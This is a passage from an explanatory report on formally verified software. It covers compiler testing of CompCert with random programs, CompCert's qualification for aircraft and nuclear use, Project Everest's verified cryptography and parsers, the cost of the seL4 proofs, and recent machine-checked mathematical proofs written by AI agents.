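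seL4's check of gcc also accepts or rejects the output of an unproved program, but there the checking tools themselves are unproved. With a verified checker, nobody has to trust or even understand the program that proposes the answer. That makes the pattern attractive for answers that come from AI systems. It requires an exact test of a right answer, however, and there is no such test for whether a piece of text is "positive and happy".

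### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) at the University of Utah tested CompCert in the same way as ordinary compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared their output, a checksum of the program's variables. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method, called differential testing, does not require anyone to know the right answer in advance.

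The difficult part was generating test programs with only one correct output. The C99 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler has a choice. If a test program contained any of them, two correct compilers could produce executables with different outputs. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it, throws away unsafe pieces, and adds checks for problems such as overflow.

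Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The reports included 79 bugs in gcc and 202 in LLVM:

| Part of the compiler | gcc | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (general optimisations) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (code for a particular processor) | 17 | 74 |
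| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

Most of these bugs made the compiler crash, which a programmer notices. The others, 29 in gcc and 66 in LLVM, produced wrong code. The gcc developers classed 25 of the 79 gcc bugs as serious enough to block a release. The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, and measures of test coverage would not have revealed the gap. With 10,000 random programs added, gcc's test suite ran 75.6% of the compiler's lines of code, up from 75.1%.

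The team found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the right-hand side is either 0 or 1, but CompCert 1.6 returned false. C requires a signed comparison here, and −1 becomes a very large number if a compiler treats it as unsigned. Partly in response, Leroy extended the verified part of the compiler to cover this kind of conversion.

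Two other bugs concerned the proof's definition of the PowerPC processor. When a function needed a lot of memory, CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The real instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the offset can't go below −32,768. The definition set no limit because CompCert's developers assumed that the assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, would reject numbers that didn't fit. It did, so no wrong program resulted. But the theorem alone would not have prevented a wrong program, because it relates the C program to the processor as defined and not to the real chip.

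The team also found a few crashes in CompCert, but none of the middle-end bugs they had found in all the other compilers. As of early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development.

Simplicity alone doesn't seem to explain CompCert's reliability. CompCert is simpler than gcc and LLVM, with fewer optimisations to get wrong, and it still performs no loop optimisations. But Yang and colleagues also tested TCC, a small compiler that doesn't optimise across statements, and found it much buggier than gcc and LLVM. CompCert's six wrong-code bugs were also all outside the verified part of the compiler, which suggests that verification helped.

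Csmith's programs also had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so six CPU-years of testing did not check how CompCert handles them. Differential testing would miss an error that all the compilers shared, although the team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

Even a very large number of tests can miss rare bugs. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through 2.1, and found no miscompilations. At the usual 95% confidence level, each version could still have an error rate of up to about three in a million. In the earlier study, LLVM 2.8 miscompiled roughly two programs in a million, after its developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found. A compiler with that error rate would pass a million-program test about one time in seven. Regehr found that gcc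 and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, did almost as well as CompCert with their optimisers off, but he expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on, as CompCert's was throughout.

Testing covers the whole path from source text to running program, including the unproved parts. It can also expose failures that the theorem allows. Leroy told Regehr that Csmith had found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in CompCert's new support for 64-bit integers, which made the compiler stop with an internal error.

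### Qualification for aircraft

According to its manual, about 90% of CompCert's algorithms have proofs, including all the optimisations and the parser. The exceptions include parts of the front end, where the project was still fixing minor issues in 2023. CompCert also relies on other people's software to preprocess the source files and to assemble and link the result. The trusted computing base includes the proof assistant, the tools that turn the proved compiler into a runnable program, and the definitions of C and of each processor.

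People can test the definition of C by running programs in an interpreter that the team has proved faithful to that definition. If a program reads beyond the end of an array, for example, the interpreter stops and reports undefined behaviour, while the compiled program carries on.

At the beginning of 2026, CompCert was qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprop airliners. Developers of airborne software follow the DO-178C standard, which has supplements for formal methods (DO-333) and software tools (DO-330). AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces some required work and nobody verifies its output. Compilers have usually not needed qualification because developers test the compiled program anyway.

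AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, reports in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) that developers of critical avionics software can for the first time claim certification credit for using a compiler. The credit is for showing that properties of the source code still hold in the compiled code, even with optimisation. It is most useful to developers who have formally verified their source code, because that work can then replace some of the tests they would otherwise need to show that the compiled code meets its detailed requirements and copes with abnormal conditions.

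The proof alone was not enough. The CompCert project calls the qualification a "huge effort", which AbsInt carried out with guidance from Airbus. AbsInt's announcement doesn't list the evidence, but an earlier qualification shows what such an effort can involve. In 2017, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880. MTU uses it for the software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, describe the evidence for each step:

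| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Source code has no undefined behaviour | Astrée, a tool that can prove the absence of run-time errors |
| Preprocessing with gcc | a test suite, and coding rules that allow only basic features |
| Parsing and type-checking | a public test suite, plus the proof of the parser |
| Compilation to assembly code | CompCert's proof |
| Assembling and linking with gcc | Valex, a tool that compares the binary with CompCert's assembly code |

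MTU also had to show that CompCert came from a structured development process and had a good record in use. MTU still tested the complete system, first in a simulator and then on a real engine.

With CompCert, MTU could switch on optimisation, which it had kept off with its previous compiler, partly to reduce the risk of compiler bugs. The calculated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%, and worst-case stack memory use by about 40%. Airbus had a similar reason for trying CompCert on flight control software years earlier. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* explains that developers at the highest safety level were using unoptimised code because its patterns of instructions were predictable, and that CompCert's proof offered another basis for trusting the output.

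MTU's supporting tools also needed qualification. An error in Astrée could cause it to miss undefined behaviour, which CompCert's theorem doesn't cover, and an error in Valex could cause it to miss a fault introduced after the verified part of the compiler had finished.

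## How did Project Everest get proved cryptography into everyday software?

Project Everest produced verified replacements for parts of existing software, so developers could use its code without building on a new kernel, as seL4 requires, or switching to a new compiler, as CompCert requires. Its code now runs inside Firefox, Linux, Python and Windows, although most of the surrounding code is unverified. AI developers who wanted proofs would probably also have to replace one part at a time, because replacing a whole training pipeline at once would be impractical.

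Microsoft Research began the project in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The original target was HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages. HTTPS encrypts connections using another protocol, TLS, which relies on cryptographic algorithms and on code that reads messages and certificates. In *Project Everest* (2026), Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues look back on what the team achieved and left undone.

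### Why cryptography suits proof

Cryptographic algorithms have exact and often short definitions. The standard for SHA-256, which reduces a message of almost any length to a 32-byte fingerprint, takes 25 pages of text, but *HACL∗*, a 2017 paper by Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, formally specifies the algorithm in 70 lines. Because the standard fixes the right answer for every input, a verified implementation can replace an unverified one without changing any results.

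Mistakes in cryptographic code are also unusually damaging, because even a small arithmetic error can let an attacker recover a private key. Between the start of 2016 and the paper's publication, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, issued 11 security notices for bugs in its core algorithms. Six were for memory errors, three for secrets leaking through timing, and two for wrong arithmetic. Programmers optimise this code heavily because so much software depends on its speed. The optimisation makes the code hard to check by eye, but each algorithm is still small enough to formally verify.

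### From a specification to C

Poly1305 is an algorithm that computes a short tag from a message and a secret key, so that the recipient can detect tampering. It works with whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p = 2¹³⁰ − 5, and after each operation it keeps only the remainder on division by p. The core of the specification is therefore:

- add(x, y) = (x + y) mod p
- mul(x, y) = (x · y) mod p

The team wrote the specification in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. Numbers in an F* specification can be as large as necessary. The specification also runs as a program, so the team could test it on published examples and also compare it with the standard by eye. Testing alone wouldn't have been enough; for example, the usual tests for SHA-256 leave out some message lengths, such as 55 bytes, that would help expose mistakes in padding the last block.

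Most processors work with 64-bit numbers, so an efficient program has to split a 130-bit number into pieces, called limbs. HACL* uses three limbs of 44, 44 and 42 bits, each stored in its own 64-bit word. The limbs a₀, a₁ and a₂ represent the number

eval(a) = (a₀ + 2⁴⁴ · a₁ + 2⁸⁸ · a₂) mod p

The programmer writes the efficient version in Low*, a part of F* that resembles C. To add b to a, the code adds b₀ to a₀, b₁ to a₁ and b₂ to a₂. The function also has a precondition, which its callers must satisfy: both arrays exist in memory, they don't overlap, and no pair of limbs has a sum too big for 64 bits. In return, the function guarantees that it changes nothing except a, and that

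eval(new a) = add(eval(old a), eval(b))

The proof is short. The new limbs represent (a₀ + b₀) + 2⁴⁴ · (a₁ + b₁) + 2⁸⁸ · (a₂ + b₂), which is the sum of the two original numbers. Taking remainders before the addition as well as after doesn't change the result. F* turns the guarantee into logical formulas and sends them to the SMT solver Z3. The programmer helps by stating two intermediate facts, one about eval and one about remainders, which F* also proves.

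A translator called KaRaMeL then deletes the proofs and writes C. Arrays remain arrays, so the first addition becomes something like `a[0] = a[0] + b[0];`. KaRaMeL keeps the original names and formats the code conventionally, so C programmers who know nothing about F* can review it.

Everest's trusted computing base is larger than that of seL4's C proof or CompCert. F* has no small core that rechecks each proof, so users must trust the whole F* type checker and Z3. They must also trust KaRaMeL, because the team proved its basic translation method correct on paper but did not verify the program itself. CompCert can compile the C code, but users who want maximum speed are likely to choose gcc or Clang, which are unverified.

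### A lost carry

HACL* leaves spare bits in each word for a reason. If the limbs had 64, 64 and 2 bits, an addition could overflow from one limb into the next, and the code would have to carry, as in school arithmetic. Here is a plausible attempt in C, with a mistake:

```
s0 = a0 + b0;   c0 = (s0 < a0);
s1 = a1 + b1;   c1 = (s1 < a1);
s1 = s1 + c0;
s2 = a2 + b2 + c1;
```

When a sum needs more than 64 bits, C drops the extra bits, so the result is smaller than either of the numbers added. The comparisons use this to detect a carry. But the code computes c1 before it adds c0, and that last addition can also overflow.

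The same mistake in decimal turns 157 + 248 into 305 instead of 405. On the right, 7 + 8 = 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1. In the middle, 5 + 4 = 9, so the program records no carry to the left. It then adds the 1 from the right, gets 10, writes 0 and loses the new carry.

With decimal digits, the middle pair adds up to 9 one time in ten. With 64-bit limbs, the pair must add up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, which happens for one random pair in 2⁶⁴, and a carry must also arrive from the right, which happens about half the time. At a billion random tests per second, the bug would take on average more than a thousand years to appear.

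A proof would have to show that s0 + 2⁶⁴ · s1 + 2¹²⁸ · s2 equals the sum of the two numbers for all inputs. In the missed case the expression is too small by 2¹²⁸, so no proof exists, and the programmer has to find out why.

Carrying is slow, and the spare bits in HACL*'s limbs let the code postpone it, but a programmer may postpone it for too long. The precondition about 64-bit sums prevents this because F* rejects any verified code that calls the function without proving that the precondition holds.

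Zinzindohoué and colleagues list four recent carry bugs in OpenSSL, two of them in Poly1305. They also describe a 2014 bug in Adam Langley's widely used code for Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The code sometimes skipped a necessary reduction modulo the prime. Langley then tried to prove that such bugs were absent, but gave up when the tools of the time couldn't handle even modular addition.

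HACL*'s version of Curve25519 closely follows Langley's. While proving it, the team noticed that some of the carries in the original were unnecessary and removed them, which few programmers would dare to do without a proof. The change saved about 3,400 processor cycles per key operation and made HACL*'s code about 2.2% faster than Langley's.

### What the proofs cover

HACL*'s proofs establish three separate properties:

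- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to it.
- **Functional correctness:** the result matches the specification on every input that satisfies the precondition.
- **Secret independence:** neither the branches that the program takes nor the memory addresses that it uses depend on secret values.

The last property guards against attackers who measure how long a program takes or which parts of memory it touches. HACL* enforces it by giving secret numbers a separate type. Code can add two secret numbers, but it can't branch on them or use them to choose an array element. It also can't divide them, because division time varies on most processors. F* would reject even the comparisons in the carry example above if the limbs were secret. To compare secret numbers, the programmer calls a function that returns 32 ones if they are equal and 32 zeros if they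 aren't, then combines the result with other values without branching.

The theorem behind this, like seL4's confidentiality theorem, compares two runs of a program. If the runs differ only in their secrets, they take the same branches and access the same addresses. The theorem applies to both the source code and the generated C. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) warns that clever compilers can undo this protection, the problem CT-CompCert addresses. The theorem doesn't cover other leaks, such as those through power consumption.

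Code can have all three properties even if the algorithm it implements is insecure. HACL* includes verified versions of SHA-1 and MD5, two obsolete hash functions. The code computes what the standards require, but that is no reason to rely on either algorithm. Showing that an algorithm is secure requires a different kind of proof, which usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

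### Vale and assembly code

C is far too slow for some algorithms. AES-GCM, which protected over 91% of secure web traffic in 2018, runs much faster with special processor instructions. The team's first verified assembly version was 3,670 times as fast as its verified C version, but OpenSSL's assembly code was still 6.5 times faster than the verified assembly.

Vale is the team's tool for verifying assembly code. It relies on an F* model of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. A programmer writes assembly instructions with preconditions and guarantees, much as in Low*. Vale converts these into a form that F* can process, and F* checks that running the instructions in the model gives the specified result. A simple printer then writes out the instructions for the assembler. A mistake in Vale can only make a proof fail, so users don't have to trust Vale, but they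 must trust the model and the printer.

The team eventually ported OpenSSL's own AES-GCM code to Vale. That code handles six blocks of data at once and mixes the instructions for encryption, authentication and fetching from memory. One researcher was convinced for two days that the code was wrong in a rare case, then found and proved an invariant that showed it was correct. The verified version is at least as fast as the original.

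Vale also checks whether code leaks secrets, using an analysis that the team proved sound. No compiler changes the code after this check, so the result applies to the instructions that run. While porting other OpenSSL code, the team found a place where that code left data derived from secrets in memory after it finished.

Another library, EverCrypt, puts the C and assembly versions behind a single interface. When a program starts, EverCrypt checks what the processor supports and picks the fastest version. The choice can't affect the results, because the versions meet the same specification.

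### Why adopters took single components

Mozilla was the first major adopter. In 2017 it added HACL*'s Curve25519 to NSS, the library that handles cryptography in Firefox. Mozilla measured the new code at 19,500 key operations per second, compared with 15,100 for the old code. Poly1305 and the encryption algorithm ChaCha20 followed in later releases, according to Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/HACL*, and about 17 of the algorithms in NSS now come from HACL*.

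Jason Donenfeld used EverCrypt's Curve25519 in the Linux kernel for WireGuard, a virtual private network. Kernel developers and Mozilla had wanted a fast new version of Curve25519 that used recent Intel instructions, but lost interest when testing exposed several bugs in it. The Everest team then produced a verified version that was even faster. Python's developers turned to HACL* after a reported vulnerability, first for hash functions and later for HMAC, which authenticates messages with a hash function.

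Each of these adopters already had a large working system and wanted to replace only a small part of it. With HACL*, they could copy a few files into their own source code, whereas most cryptographic libraries have to be installed whole. The C code was also readable, which reassured them that they could maintain it if the researchers moved on. Speed was essential, and Ahman and colleagues write that many conversations with potential users would never have started without it.

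Bhargavan judges in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that verifying all of OpenSSL would take too much effort, so the team couldn't have offered to replace everything. Adopters also didn't want everything the team finished. Outside users have never asked for EverCrypt's automatic choice of the fastest version of an algorithm, because most already had unverified code that did this and recognised more processors.

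Fitting the library into other people's software took further work. Python needed code that copes when the computer runs out of memory, which the original proofs hadn't fully modelled, so the team revised both the code and the proofs. Preconditions were a more general problem, because F* checks that verified callers satisfy them but can't check Firefox or Python. The team therefore added checks that run whenever an outside program calls the library. These can catch an invalid length, for example, but C code generally can't tell whether a pointer still refers to valid memory.

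### Network parsers in Windows

One of Everest's biggest deployments was in parsing rather than cryptography. A parser reads a string of bytes and works out which fields they contain. The team had built EverParse to generate verified parsers for TLS messages. In 2018 Barry Bond, an engineer on the project, suggested using it to protect the Windows kernel. The team and Microsoft's security specialists then looked at past vulnerabilities to choose where to start, and settled on the network code of Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one computer.

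Programmers describe a message format in a language called 3D, and EverParse generates C code that accepts only messages in that format. In *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) give the example of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Each TCP packet begins with a header of variable length, and one field gives that length in units of four bytes. The header takes up at least 20 bytes and can't be longer than the packet, so the description includes the condition

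20 ≤ 4 × length field ≤ packet size

If a programmer forgets a check like this in handwritten C, the program may read or write outside the packet. In 2019, Linux developers added a missing check to their TCP code, in a file that had been in the kernel for about 20 years.

EverParse's proofs also guarantee that the parser never reads any part of a message twice. Hyper-V needs this guarantee because a malicious virtual machine may be able to change a message while the host computer is reading it. Suppose the host reads a length of 100, checks that 100 bytes will fit, and then reads the length again before copying the data. If the virtual machine has meanwhile changed the length to 5,000, the copy overflows. Microsoft's engineers would not deploy the code without this guarantee, so the researchers had to extend their proofs in time for a product deadline.

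About 5,000 lines of 3D now produce around 30,000 lines of C, which handle more than a hundred kinds of message. EverParse met the product teams' limit of a 2% loss in network throughput. In some cases the new code was faster than the old, despite performing more checks, because it avoids copying data. Attackers have strong reasons to probe these parsers, which check all the traffic in and out of the network virtualisation layer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Even so, Ahman and colleagues report that the code has run in production for five years without incident, though that doesn't show that every format description is right.

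When a format changes, engineers edit its description and regenerate the C code. They have never patched the generated code by hand. When they only want to make a description clearer, they use F* to prove that the new version accepts the same messages as the old one.

### Specification archaeology

TLS and SHA-256 have public standards, but Hyper-V's protocols were Microsoft's own, and often the only full account of a format was the behaviour of the existing parser. Before the team could prove anything, it had to work out what the parser was supposed to do, which Ahman and colleagues call "specification archaeology". The team read documents and old code, described the format in the 3D language, and ran the old and new parsers on the same messages to look for differences. Ramananandro reports in *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* that this took about one person-year for Hyper-V's network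 code.

Each difference called for a decision. For example, the old parser might accept messages with a nonzero value in a field that should be zero. If the new description forbids this, an old device driver that sends such messages may lose its network connection. If the description allows it, the verified parser keeps behavior that nobody intended. The proofs can't determine which description to choose, because the generated code will be correct for either one. They do guarantee that the new parser won't reproduce any unsafe memory access in the old one.

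Training code is often in a similar state. Engineers who rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 experiment for Hugging Face had to study the released code to find out which small choices affected the result. Before verifying such code, a team would have to decide which of those choices were intended.

### What Everest left unfinished

The team never attempted HTTPS itself, and it only partly verified TLS. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on algorithms and keys. The record layer then uses those keys to protect the data. The team verified a fast record layer, including a proof of its cryptographic security. It also wrote a complete implementation of the handshake that worked with other people's software, but it never finished the proof.

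The handshake was hard partly because of how TLS 1.3, the current version, derives its keys. Some information that distinguishes one connection from another enters the calculation only at the end, so connections may share internal keys, and the proof can't treat them separately. The team developed a new method for such proofs and used it to prove the key calculation secure on paper, but didn't manage to connect that proof to the code. They had planned to prove in a single step that the low-level code was both correct and cryptographically secure, and nobody on the team was an expert in everything this required. Ahman and colleagues now think that an intermediate model between the code and the cryptographic proof might have helped. The pandemic also made collaboration harder, and in 2020 the developers of F* turned to deploying EverParse in Windows.

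The unfinished work was still useful. Microsoft used the handshake code in its implementation of QUIC, a newer protocol for fast connections, until its standard Windows library supported TLS 1.3. The team also analysed drafts of TLS 1.3, which led to a change in the standard that protects against attackers who trick two computers into using an older, weaker version of TLS.

A later project, Bert13, came much closer to the original goal. It is an implementation of TLS 1.3 in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors by design. A tool called Hax translates the code for three different provers:

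| Prover | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| F* | the code runs without run-time errors and handles message formats correctly |
| SSProve, built on Rocq | the key calculation is secure, following Everest's proof on paper |
| ProVerif | the protocol keeps data confidential and authenticates the parties |

The cryptographic algorithms come from HACL*. Together, these results cover the implementation from end to end, but no single theorem combines them, so people have to judge whether the three translations describe the same program and whether each proof supplies what the others assume. Ahman and colleagues doubt that a single theorem would make any practical difference to adopters, given the effort it would take.

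## What did the proofs cost, and has AI made them cheaper?

Verified software is rare mainly because it takes so much skilled labour. The seL4 team spent about nine times as long on the proof and its tools as on designing and writing the kernel. In the autumn of 2026, two teams of AI agents each wrote a machine-checked proof of a famous mathematical theorem within weeks, so AI is clearly reducing some of this labour. How much that helps with software depends on which tasks took the labour.

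### The size of the three projects

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives totals for seL4 as of 2009, when the team finished its first proof. Leroy (2011) gives totals for CompCert in *Verifying a compiler*, and Ahman and colleagues give them for Everest.

| Project | Program | Proof text | Ratio | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 23 to 1 | about 25 person-years, mostly 2005–2009 |
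| CompCert, 2011 | part of the Coq text | 50,000 lines of Coq, including the compiler | no separate counts | 4 person-years |
| HACL*, 2026 | 135,000 lines of C and assembly | 245,000 lines of F* and Vale, including the code | 1.8 to 1 | part of Everest |
| All of Everest, 2026 | varies by component | 1.3 million lines of F* | varies | 25 people at the start, with a five-year plan from 2016 |

seL4 and CompCert can't be compared by lines of proof per line of code. The seL4 team wrote the C by hand and then wrote 23 lines of proof for each line of C. CompCert has no such ratio because its team used Coq both to program the compiler and to prove it correct, as Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

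HACL*'s 245,000 lines combine specifications, code and proofs, and a tool generates the C from them. One generic piece of source can produce many versions of an algorithm, which makes the ratio of source to C look better. Noise*, an Everest offshoot covering 59 related key-exchange protocols, is an extreme case. Its 40,000 lines of source could generate more than three million lines of C, or 75 for each line of source.

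Automation accounts for part of the difference. The Z3 solver proves more than 600,000 statements in Everest's code without step-by-step instructions. But it works less well when many pieces of memory refer to one another. A library for doubly linked lists, a data structure that programming students learn early, took one member of the team more than six months.

Nobody has published a total in person-years for Everest. Multiplying its 25 people by five years to get 125 would be unreliable, because the 25 had different levels of involvement and many students and interns joined later. Leroy's figure of four person-years for CompCert is more reliable, but it covers only the proof as it stood in 2011 and none of the later work to qualify the compiler for aircraft.

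### Where seL4's person-years went

The seL4 team has published the most detailed accounts. This is its breakdown of the original project:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and a mathematical model of C | 9 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
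| Total | 22.7 |

Other totals range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they include different things. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives 25 for the whole verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and about 12 for verifying the kernel itself, which is close to the table's 11.5 for specifications and proofs. Trustworthy Systems also gives 25, but includes designing and coding the kernel. All of these are rough estimates because the team did not record its hours carefully until later work.

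The nine person-years of work on tools would not need to be repeated. The team estimated that building a similar kernel with those tools would take about eight person-years, six of them for the proof.

Later theorems about seL4 also took less work than the first. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was about a tenth of the effort it would have needed without the earlier proof. The confidentiality proof took 3.4 person-years, nearly half of which went into removing choices from the specification that could leak information and repairing the existing proofs to match. Checking the compiled binary took another two person-years.

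### The price of a line of code

Klein converts the 25 person-years into about $700 per line of code, and the 12 person-years into less than $350. He expected a repeat by the same team to cost about $230 per line. Potts and colleagues give $362 per line for the correctness proof and another $78 for the security proofs, and expected a repeat to cost around $200 per line. They put the going rate at $200–400 per line of critical code.

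The $700 and $362 per-line figures cover almost the same amount of work. Klein's $700 is based on 25 person-years, and the later $362 on the 22.7 in the table. If both calculations divide the total cost by 8,700 lines, Klein's figure implies about $244,000 per person-year and the later one about $139,000, so most of the difference comes from the assumed cost of labour.

The seL4 team usually compares its figures with $1,000 per line, a rule of thumb for software certified at level EAL6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. EAL6 is the second-highest level and doesn't require a proof about the code. The team's 2016 blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* traces a similar number to Green Hills, a company that sells a high-assurance kernel. That estimate included evaluation and certification, which seL4's figures leave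 out, and Klein calls the comparison "not entirely fair". A figure of $10,000 per line in early material about seL4 is a misprint.

According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, verified software costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering, while the blog post says two to three times. The two estimates probably use different baselines. A standard cost model predicts four person-years for a program like seL4, which took 22.7, more than five times as many. The blog post compares seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that took about six person-years, and leaves out the nine person-years spent on seL4's tools, which gives a factor of 2.3.

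### Larger programs

These prices apply to a program of about 10,000 lines, and the price per line probably rises with size. Klein and colleagues looked for patterns in seL4's records and found three:

- The length of the specification of a kernel call grows in proportion to the length of its code.
- The effort that a proof takes grows in proportion to its length.
- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, measured by how many definitions the statement depends on.

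Doubling the size of a program appears to quadruple the work of verifying it. If verifying 10,000 lines takes 12 person-years, verifying 100,000 lines of similar code would take 1,200 person-years, rather than the 120 it would take if the work grew in proportion to size.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The three studies measured different parts of the project, and the third pattern was much weaker until the researchers ignored definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Others tested this pattern on about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs and found it in about 50, though software proofs were among the best fits. The rule should matter less for programs that divide into independent parts. Microkernels are hard to divide this way, and Klein expected application code to be a better target, but he still considered functional correctness out of reach for systems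 with millions of lines of code.

Better programming languages had reduced the work of verification before AI did. The seL4 group designed the language Cogent, whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct, so people only have to verify the shorter Cogent program. In a trial on two operations of a file system, verification took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The blog post warns against reading too much into such small pieces of code, and the file systems written in Cogent used about twice as much processor time as those written in C. Rust also helps, because its rules limit which parts of a program can change a piece of memory. The verification tool Verus therefore doesn't have to reason about all of memory at once and, according to Ahman and colleagues, can check proofs orders of magnitude faster.

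### What a change costs

A proof applies to one version of a program, so each change may break it. The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after every change to see which parts need repair. Its experience varies enormously:

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small, local optimisation | about a day | 2–3 days |
| A new call that combines several existing ones | a day | less than a week |
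| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Single-use "reply" capabilities | no figure given | about a year |

(The last two rows are in person-months and person-years.)

The amount of code changed is a poor guide to the effort of re-verifying it. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 changed less than 5% of the kernel's code, but re-verifying the kernel took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had always strictly limited when it could create or delete a capability. Reply capabilities are created during a message and disappear after one use, so they broke several invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. Some of the conditions the team then tried to prove were false, and the team had to prove each changed invariant again for every operation in the kernel.

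Proof work on this scale discourages small improvements. By 2014 the team had a version of the fast message route that took 188 processor cycles, while the verified one took 227. They could in principle have verified the faster version, but the best code depends on the processor and keeps changing, and they judged that repeated proofs brought diminishing returns. But verified code needs almost no bug fixes, which are normally one of the most common reasons for changing a program. The proof can also help programmers make changes. In one case, a known invariant let them replace a patch of about 20 lines with a single line.

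As the kernel gained features and theorems, its proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and over 600,000 by 2017, and all of them have to be maintained.

### When the tools change

Everest's largest maintenance problems came from its tools. The team was developing the F* language while writing HACL* in it, and in 2017 and 2018 the language changed so fast that HACL* stayed on an old version. Ahman and colleagues report that catching up took nearly a year. The team also stayed on a 2019 version of Z3 until 2024. It developed a better way to reason about memory but never seriously tried to convert its existing code, because there was so much of it.

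Solver instability is one reason to avoid upgrades. An SMT solver uses rules of thumb to guide its search, and a tiny change to its input can redirect that search. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but it can turn a proof that took a fraction of a second into one that never finishes. The solver then returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and the programmer can't tell whether the code is wrong or the solver failed to find a valid proof.

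Other researchers found that 2–5% of the proofs in projects of this kind were unstable. Everest's rate must be far lower, because if even 0.001% of its 600,000 statements failed at random, about six would fail each time the team rebuilt the project. But the team worked hard to achieve that rate, and new proofs still fail more often. A change by one developer can also break another's proof, which leads to awkward arguments about who should fix it.

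The team found several ways to make proofs more stable. F* can record which facts the Z3 solver used, then supply only those next time. Programmers can hide irrelevant definitions, spell out intermediate steps, or try a proof with several random seeds before accepting it. In the team's experience, the queries that break are usually those that take Z3 more than a second. These make up 0.74% of queries but use about half of the solver's total time, while half of all queries finish within 17 milliseconds.

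Sometimes the team had to give up automation to keep proofs stable. HACL* lets a program hash a long message in pieces. The proofs for this feature broke so often that the team rewrote almost all of it, spelling out by hand the reasoning about memory that they had hoped to leave to Z3.

### Mathematical proofs by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The following month Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, 24 days.

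Dozens of agents work in parallel, and their computing time costs money that a count of days leaves out. But 11 days of one researcher's time is far less than the 11 person-years that people spent on seL4's two refinement proofs. Length no longer seems to be an obstacle either. The seL4 proof of 2009 would fill about 3,500 printed pages, while the human proof of the classification fills about 15,000, and a formal proof is usually longer than the prose version.

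A proof assistant checks every step of the agents' work, so nobody has to trust the agents, just as nobody has to trust CompCert's register allocator. The check also shows immediately whether an attempt has worked, so the agents can keep trying without a person judging each one.

The breakdown for seL4 gives a rough limit on what such agents could save in a similar project. If the tools already existed and AI wrote both refinement proofs at no cost, the kernel's design, code and specifications would still take 2.7 of the 22.7 person-years, or about 12%. At the labour cost behind the $362 figure, that is about $43 per line. The real saving would be smaller, because the eight person-years spent on the upper proof included finding errors in the design and specification and deciding how to correct them.

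### Why a settled theorem is an easier target

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader can compare that sentence with its formal version in a minute, and once the proof assistant accepts the proof, there is little left to check. Stating the classification takes many more definitions, but mathematicians had settled the list of groups decades earlier. Both theorems also already had written proofs that the agents could follow.

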